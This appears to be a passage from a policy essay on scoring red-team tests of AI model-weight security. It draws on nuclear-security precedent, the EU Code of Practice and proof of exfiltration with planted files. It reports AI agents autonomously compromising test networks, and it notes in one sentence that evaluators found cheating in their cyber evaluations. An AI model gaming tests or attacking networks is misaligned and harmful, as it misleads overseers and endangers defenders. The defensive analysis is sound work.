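Models that got further on average also finished more often, so partial progress is evidence of a model's chance of finishing. But the average doesn't show how often a model finishes, which is what a defender most needs to know. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got about halfway on average, yet it took over the whole network in one of its ten runs. The other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. Opus 4.6 never finished, but with only ten runs its true chance of finishing could have been as high as 26 per cent, so the table doesn't show that Kimi K3 was more likely to finish.

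Partial results can also turn into full ones quickly, so a developer reassured by an attacker's halfway score in February could have been wrong by April. No model had completed the network before Mythos Preview did so in three runs out of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed it in six out of ten. The product rule helps explain such jumps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that passed each one 93 per cent of the time would finish about one run in ten, and a model that passed each one 98.4 per cent of the time would finish about six in ten.

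Real steps vary in difficulty, and the scores don't show what stopped a model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model may stall because one step needs a skill it lacks, or because it can't keep a long operation on course. The difference matters for prediction because an attacker that lacks one skill may finish once somebody supplies it, while one that can't stay on course will probably get stuck again a few steps later.

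A developer also should not use these completion rates as stage probabilities in its own chain. The agents started with access to the network, faced no defenders and were not penalized for setting off alerts, so the rates apply to an intruder already inside a weakly protected company where nobody is watching. Some recorded successes may also have come from cheating, which AISI reported in July that it had found in all of its cyber evaluations.

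In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) also started agents inside undefended networks. A human expert divided one attack into ten subtasks, and no agent following that plan reached the last three, even in the best runs. The researchers rightly left those subtasks blank instead of scoring them zero. A developer whose results for the last stage are all blank can conclude only that the chance of theft is no higher than the chance of reaching that stage.

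Lohrasbi and colleagues also argue that success rates don't show how many attempts an agent needed. In a network without defenders, an agent that guesses the right login on its twentieth attempt scores the same as one that guesses it on its first. If each attempt carried a 5 per cent risk of detection, the slower agent would have only a 36 per cent chance of making all twenty unnoticed. They also found that the models used to check each agent's work often overestimated its success, which is a good reason to require a captured flag as proof that the agent completed a stage.

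### Tests that end before the attacker would

When a time limit cuts off some attempts, the probability of passing a stage becomes uncertain. Suppose ten teams attempt the last stage. One succeeds, the defences stop six, and three run out of time. The success rate is 10 per cent if the unfinished attempts would all have failed and 40 per cent if they would all have succeeded. Leaving them out gives one in seven, or 14 per cent, but this could mislead because the slow attempts may well have been the careful ones. A scorer should report the range and how long each unfinished attempt lasted.

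Limits have the same effect on AI agents. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on narrower hacking tasks, the estimated length of task it could complete rose from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. AISI treats a score that is still rising at the cut-off as a lower bound on what the model can do.

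A score that has stopped rising is more reassuring than one still rising when time runs out. In DeepRed, the agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of the 60 steps and then tended to get lost, so a longer run might not have helped them much. A red team can check its log to see whether it was still making progress when its time ran out.

Real attackers can also take far longer than testers. If an intruder who can read the weights has a 1 per cent chance each week of getting them out, a longer stay raises the total chance, but by how much depends on whether anyone is looking for the intruder.

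| Defenders' response | Chance of theft in three weeks | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| They never remove the intruder | 3% | 41% |
| They have a 20% chance each week of removing the intruder | 2.4% | 4.8% |

One of these two companies is more than eight times as likely as the other to lose its weights to a patient attacker, but the number of thefts in a three-week test would hardly distinguish them. The difference would appear in the record of what the defenders noticed and did, so it matters a great deal whether a test stopped because of the defences or because time ran out, as in CISA's exercises.

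The ten clean tests of the last stage are also weaker evidence of security against an intruder who keeps trying. If each test lasted three weeks and nobody removed the red teams, the developer has 30 weeks without a theft. The 95 per cent upper bound on the weekly chance of theft is then about 9.5 per cent. At that bound, an intruder who kept trying for a year would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The earlier bound of 26 per cent applies only to an intruder who gives up after three weeks.

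The weekly chance probably wouldn't stay constant. Red teams try their best ideas first, and a hardware limit on outgoing data doesn't get weaker the longer an attacker studies it. But a new software flaw or a careless change to the network can open a route that didn't exist during the test. A developer making claims about a year-long attacker therefore needs evidence that its defenders would find and remove the intruder, or that the control would hold even if they didn't.

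## Whether a stage short of exfiltration should fail the test

Even a developer that estimates the chance of theft well has to decide how far an intruder can get before the test counts as a failure. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has long faced a similar decision at the sites where it keeps nuclear weapons and the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them. Its guards can try to stop attackers from reaching the material, from doing anything with it, or from leaving with it.

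### How the Energy Department chooses

DOE calls these strategies denial of access, denial of task and containment. Each has a rough equivalent for model weights.

| Strategy | At a nuclear site | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of access | Attackers never reach the material | Intruders never read usable weights |
| Denial of task | Attackers reach the material, but guards interrupt them before they finish | Intruders read the weights, but somebody locks them out before they can copy the file |
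| Containment | Attackers get hold of the material but can't take it off the site | Intruders copy the file inside the network but can't send it out |

By this scheme, the analyst who locked the account in the invented exercise achieved denial of task.

DOE's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), a draft of the rules for the contractors that run the sites, required denial where unauthorised access was itself an unacceptable risk, for example because an intruder could set off a nuclear explosion or assemble a crude bomb on the spot. Containment was for preventing unauthorised removal, including of smaller quantities that a thief could combine into a dangerous one. If either strategy failed, armed guards had to recapture the material or chase the thieves.

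DOE made the distinction more precise in May 2003, in a classified policy that GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) describes. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that one site had to use denial of task to prevent the theft of a complete weapon or test device. Other sites could use containment with recapture to prevent the theft of nuclear material, but had to use denial of access or denial of task if attackers might be able to improvise a bomb from it.

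The rule was stricter because attackers could act quickly. *Testimony of Danielle Brian, POGO's Executive Director, on Inadequate Security* explains that attackers who reach certain kinds of material can make such a bomb in minutes. Trapping them inside the building would not help if they could detonate it there. Brian's organization, the Project On Government Oversight, was a watchdog group that wanted tighter security at the sites.

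The policy also had to clarify what "denial" meant, after the Energy Secretary ordered sites to adopt it in October 2001. Some understood it as keeping attackers away from the material, and others as interrupting attackers who had already reached it. Some sites estimated that full denial of access would cost them between $30 million and $200 million, and an official at one thought the site would need as many as 30 full-scale mock battles a year to comply. An AI developer's promise to "deny access to the weights" is similarly ambiguous, because access could mean opening an encrypted file, reading decrypted weights or sending questions to the model.

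DOE continued to prefer stopping attackers early. In a planning manual, DOE (2005) told sites to position guards to stop attackers as far from the target as possible. DOE's *Physical Protection* (2005) called for barriers at the target so that sites would depend less on recapture. *Physical Security Systems*, from NNSA, the DOE agency responsible for nuclear weapons, presents denial as the main strategy and recapture as the backup.

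DOE's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) still required a denial or containment strategy for the most dangerous assets. The order that replaced it in August, DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), lets each site develop its own strategies, which a federal official must approve. The precedent is therefore no longer a fixed rule even at DOE, but it offers a way to reason about which stage should count as failure.

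The reasoning from nuclear security applies only partly to AI developers. Guards can chase a stolen container of plutonium, but nobody can recapture a copied file, so a developer that relies on containment has no fallback if it fails. However, an intruder who can read the weights must still copy a very large file, which gives defenders more time than they would have with nuclear material that could explode within minutes. An intruder who can run the model in place can do harm at once, but loses that ability when the defenders remove them.

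A research secret is lost as soon as the intruder understands it. DOE's 1997 draft similarly required sites to detect or deter the unauthorised disclosure of classified information as well as its removal.

### What counts as failure for model weights today

RAND's security levels seem to count an attack as thwarted if the attacker doesn't get the weights. That criterion is suitable for judging a company's whole defence, but it doesn't show how to score a single exercise in which the red team read the weights and an analyst detected the access.

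The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, covers unauthorised access and unauthorised releases as well as model theft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit to enough security to keep the risks from all three "acceptable". They don't have to do this for a model less capable than one anybody can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little.

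*Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a summary by the security professionals' association ASIS International, describes the same commitment as a duty to prevent unauthorised releases, access or theft. If developers had to prevent all unauthorised access, a red team that reached the weights would have shown a breach of the Code. But under the actual commitment, the developer can argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

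The safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires each signatory to send the EU's AI Office a report on its model. The report must describe the signatory's security goal, including which attackers it aims to stop, and explain how its protections meet that goal and how far they follow RAND's advice. The signatory must also supply any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The reporting requirements don't specify the stage of an attack at which a red-team test counts as failed.

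Signatories to the Code have to list in their report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. If such a condition occurs and seriously undermines the case, they have to update the report. Near misses can also be grounds for an update. The Code leaves it to the developer whether to list "a red team reads usable weights without help" as a condition, which would give that result a consequence.

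Anthropic limits outgoing data to stop intruders who are already inside its network from taking data out. By that standard, the defense fails when data leaves the network. But in its public statements about these limits, Anthropic doesn't define what counts as passing a test.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines success for a different kind of attack, in which someone tries to copy a model's abilities through its answers. A company that can do that could also define success for a red team that reaches the weights.

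### Only proven removal fails

The simplest rule for a red-team contract is that the developer fails if a readable copy of the planted file leaves the company, and otherwise passes. RAND's definitions come closest to this rule, and DOE's containment strategy is based on the same idea.

The main appeal of counting only exfiltration as a failure is that it measures the one loss a developer can't reverse. The rule also lets a company plan for some compromised laptops and give testers a starting position inside the network without failing the test on the first day.

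A pass may prove very little. Suppose the analyst in the invented exercise notices a huge overnight archive on six nights out of ten, and nothing else would stop the transfer. The company could pass after a single run, even though it should expect to lose the file in about four runs out of ten.

The word "proven" causes a further problem when a developer applies the rule to real intrusions. An intruder may have deleted the logs, and a developer that requires proof would then be treating the missing logs as evidence that nothing was stolen. DOE's 2026 order, by contrast, classes a security incident as a violation if loss or compromise has occurred or somebody suspects that it has. The lesser category, an infraction, is a breach of procedure that caused no loss but could if nobody corrected it. The engineer's saved password would be an infraction until somebody stole it.

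Supporters of the rule can answer that a weak pass calls for more tests of exfiltration rather than a different definition of failure. This is a good answer if the company runs those tests, but not if it commissions only one exercise every year or two.

### Reading usable weights fails

Under a stricter contract, the developer would fail once the red team shows that it can read decrypted weights, even if it never exfiltrates them. DOE's denial of access is a precedent for this. The EU Code is a partial precedent because it names unauthorised access alongside theft, but it allows an acceptable level of risk from either.

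An attacker who can read the weights has done most of the searching and only has to package the file and send it out. Only outbound controls and the people monitoring the system can then stop the theft. A rule that fails the test at read access is also less subject to luck than one that requires the weights to be removed, because the result doesn't depend on whether an analyst happened to look at the right screen.

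Some machines have to hold usable weights for a developer to serve its customers, so they can't stay shut most of the time as a plutonium vault can. The developer may also have limited outgoing data so tightly that even a compressed copy of the weights would take a year to remove. Failing that developer because a red team reached the weights would give it no credit for its best defence and little reason to build one.

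Excluding access that the developer granted answers the first objection. The second justifies an exception, but only if the limit holds up under testing. The developer can give several capable teams full access to the planted weights and let them try to beat the limit. If they all fail, containment is a reasonable strategy for that cluster, much as DOE accepted it for material that nobody could turn into a bomb on the spot. Until then, nobody knows whether the limit works, so the test should count as failed if an intruder reads the weights.

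### Too many broken or untested barriers fail

Another approach is to list, before the test begins, the barriers between an outsider and a stolen copy. Afterwards, the testers mark each barrier as held, broken or untested, and the developer fails if too many are broken or untested. DOE's 2005 manual on physical protection called for a similar layout, with security areas nested inside one another and the strictest in the middle, but for designing sites rather than scoring them.

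This rule is attractive because it gives a developer no credit for a barrier the red team never reached. A test stopped early can't produce a pass, and neither can one in which only the last barrier holds if the contract requires two to hold.

However, any number of barriers the contract picks will be somewhat arbitrary, because a password prompt counts as much as a hardware limit on outgoing data. Barriers can also fail together. A single stolen administrator account might open the cluster, decrypt the file and switch off the alarm, so the list would count one barrier as three.

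An outside tester could fix part of this by approving the list of barriers and merging any that a single credential would defeat, but the remaining barriers would still differ in strength. If a company keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, that barrier may protect them more than all the others combined, and a count can't reflect this. The rule is probably more useful for checking whether a pass means anything than for measuring how secure a developer is.

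### No verdict, only a profile

The testers could also omit the verdict and report each stage separately, with the effort it took, any help they received, why they stopped and how quickly the defenders reacted. The European bank tests work roughly like this, producing detailed findings but no pass mark.

A profile keeps the information that a company needs for repairs. A head of security who sees only "fail" can't tell whether to spend next year's budget on securing the cluster's login or on blocking exfiltration. A profile also avoids arguments about borderline cases, because the testers can describe what happened.

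Somebody still has to decide, for example, whether the company may train a more dangerous model on the same cluster. Executives who want to go ahead can cite the most reassuring result in the profile, much as the security vendors picked favourable numbers from MITRE's grid.

One remedy is to name in advance the person who must accept the risk. Under the Department of Energy's 2005 planning manual, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could accept a high risk, while an Under Secretary could accept a moderate one. Under the department's 2026 order, security risk must still be accepted by federal officials, not by the contractors that run the sites.

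AI developers have no equivalent official. The EU Code does require signatories to explain how they decided to proceed and whether outsiders informed the decision, which is a partial safeguard. But a chief executive who signs off on a risk may also gain the most from releasing the model, so the test should report both a profile and a verdict whenever an important decision depends on it.

### Can a planted file prove removal?

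A developer can't let testers exfiltrate its real weights, so a test of the last stage needs a substitute. A planted dummy file works well if the developer is careful about what it accepts as proof of exfiltration.

Supplying the file's checksum, a short string that software calculates from the whole file, proves only that the red team could read the file. The team could calculate the checksum on the company's own cluster and send out only the 32-byte result. A secret phrase hidden at the start of the file is even weaker evidence, because a tester could photograph it.

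It would be better for the developer to wait until the red team has lost all its access and then ask for the contents of randomly chosen blocks of the file. If the dummy file contains random data and the team removed 90 per cent of it, the chance that the team can answer all 100 of 100 requests is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A team with 99 per cent of the file would still pass 37 per cent of the time, and the developer would need about 460 requests to bring that below 1 per cent. If the contract counts a smaller amount as a theft, to allow for compression, the team can declare which part it holds and answer questions about that part.

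Stealing random data doesn't prove that the team could run a stolen model. To run one, a thief also needs the settings that go with the weights and software that can load them. The developer could test this by planting a large, publicly available model, which nobody would gain much by stealing, and requiring the team to run it on an outside computer. Secret changes to the planted model would prevent the team from using the public copy instead.

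The dummy also has to be as hard to steal as the real weights. Researchers' programs open the real weights throughout the day, but nobody uses the dummy, so any access to it is suspicious and defenders could monitor it far more easily. The dummy can also be too easy to steal if the developer forgets to encrypt it. The developer should therefore give the dummy the same permissions, keys and backups as a real model, and have ordinary programs read it regularly.

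The testers can partly check whether the dummy is a realistic substitute for the real weights without removing anything valuable. The few employees who know about the test could ask the testers to report the real model's values at a handful of positions. If the testers can read the dummy but not the real weights, the dummy was too easy a target. If the developer gets these details right, removal of the dummy is strong evidence that the real weights could be taken by the same route.

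### What each rule rewards

A developer usually pays for the test and sets its limits, so it can influence the verdict without becoming more secure. If only exfiltration counts as failure, the easiest way to pass is to keep the test short. A three-week version of the hypothetical exercise would have ended while the red team was still searching the engineer's laptop.

Tight rules of engagement have the same effect. A developer might reasonably forbid testers to touch the cluster during an important training run. But if the run lasts all six weeks of the exercise, the testers can't steal anything from that cluster, and the developer passes automatically.

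The European bank tests limit such behaviour by setting a 12-week minimum and having an authority approve the targets. An AI developer could adopt the minimum length immediately, but for the approval it would have to find an outsider willing to review the scope and give that person the power to refuse it.

An early-stage rule, such as one that fails the company if the red team compromises a laptop, creates the opposite problem. A company with $10 million to spend might put $9 million into email filters and laptop security and do little to prevent exfiltration, since the test result wouldn't depend on it. If the contract instead gives the red team a foothold and scores what follows, the company would prefer to offer one that is easy to defend, such as a receptionist's locked-down computer with no route to the cluster, rather than the laptop of an engineer who works on the models.

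If a stage short of exfiltration can fail the test, a red team that reaches that stage in the first week has less reason to spend five more weeks testing the defences closest to the weights.

Failing a developer when the red team reads usable weights encourages better spending, because encryption and tighter permissions can both prevent that. This rule still rewards developers for keeping tests short. Counting barriers removes that reward but encourages developers to list many trivial ones.

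DOE's history suggests that these pressures are real. Officials at all levels told GAO that budget concerns had played a large role in the 2003 policy, which set the size of the attack that each site had to withstand. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford. If an agency guarding nuclear weapons changed the threat it planned for to fit its budget, a company racing its competitors could easily change its definition of failure. The developer should at least set the rule before the test and give a copy to somebody outside the company.

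### Scoring the invented exercise

Suppose the developer in the invented exercise had listed five barriers: the laptop's defences, the cluster's login, the controls on reading the file, the monitoring of large copies, and the limit on outgoing data. Under the barrier rule, the developer fails if four or more are broken or untested. In the original story, the first three broke. The monitoring held because the analyst locked the account, and the limit went untested because the transfer never began. The developer therefore fails, with three barriers broken and one untested.

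The contract also needs a clause about leg-ups, the help given to the red team during the exercise. Suppose that under this clause, reading the weights still counts as a failure if the help only saved time, but not if it got the red team past a defence that had stopped it. Each row below the first changes one fact in the original story.

| What changes | Only removal fails | Reading usable weights fails | Two barriers must hold | What the profile records |
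|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail (1 held) | The team read the weights unaided, and one analyst stopped it |
| The cluster needs a physical key that the team can't get around, so the developer supplies one | Pass | Pass | Pass (2 held) | The login held, and the team got further only with the key |
| The team needs more time to crack a stolen password, so the developer supplies it | Pass | Fail | Fail (1 held) | The login is untested, and the help saved time |
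| The file is encrypted, and the team looks for the decryption key without success | Pass | Pass | Pass (2 held) | The team opened the file but couldn't use it |
| The exercise ends after week four | Pass | Pass | Fail (0 held) | The team had the cluster's password and was still advancing |
| The exercise ends just after the team reads the file | Pass | Fail | Fail (0 held) | Nobody tested the monitoring or the exit |
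| The analyst misses the archive and the file leaves | Fail | Fail | Fail (0 held) | Every barrier broke |

The removal verdict changes only in the last row. Adding encryption or a physical key does not affect it, so a developer that spent a year improving both would get the same "pass" as before. The developer also couldn't tell from the verdict how close it had come to failing.

Changing the leg-up shows why the contract has to cover help given to the team explicitly. In both versions, the developer gives the team a way into the cluster, and the team then reads the weights. As in the bank tests, the developer gets credit for the key, which stopped the team, but not for the password, which only delayed it.

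Encryption changes two verdicts, but the barrier verdict depends on whether the team tried to get the decryption key. If the analyst had locked the account before the team started looking for the key, nobody would know how well the developer protected it. The controls on reading the file would count as untested, and the developer would fail because only one barrier had held. The developer would still pass under the reading rule, but on much weaker evidence.

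If reading the file counts as failure, the verdict can depend on when time runs out. If the exercise ends after week four, the developer passes because the team hasn't yet used the password it found. If it ends a little later, just after the team reads the file, the developer fails, even though its security is the same. Under the barrier rule, the developer fails in both cases, which is harsh when the team has only taken over one laptop and found one password.

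A third verdict, "inconclusive", would solve most of this. The developer would fail if the red team read usable weights by itself or with help that only saved time. It would pass if its defences stopped the team first. The result would be inconclusive if time ran out or the rules of engagement stopped the team first. Separate tests that start with access to the weights would still use the removal rule, because they test only exfiltration.

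Of the seven versions, only the one that ends after week four would be inconclusive. In that case, the developer should extend the contract by two weeks, since the red team already has the password and only needs to try it.
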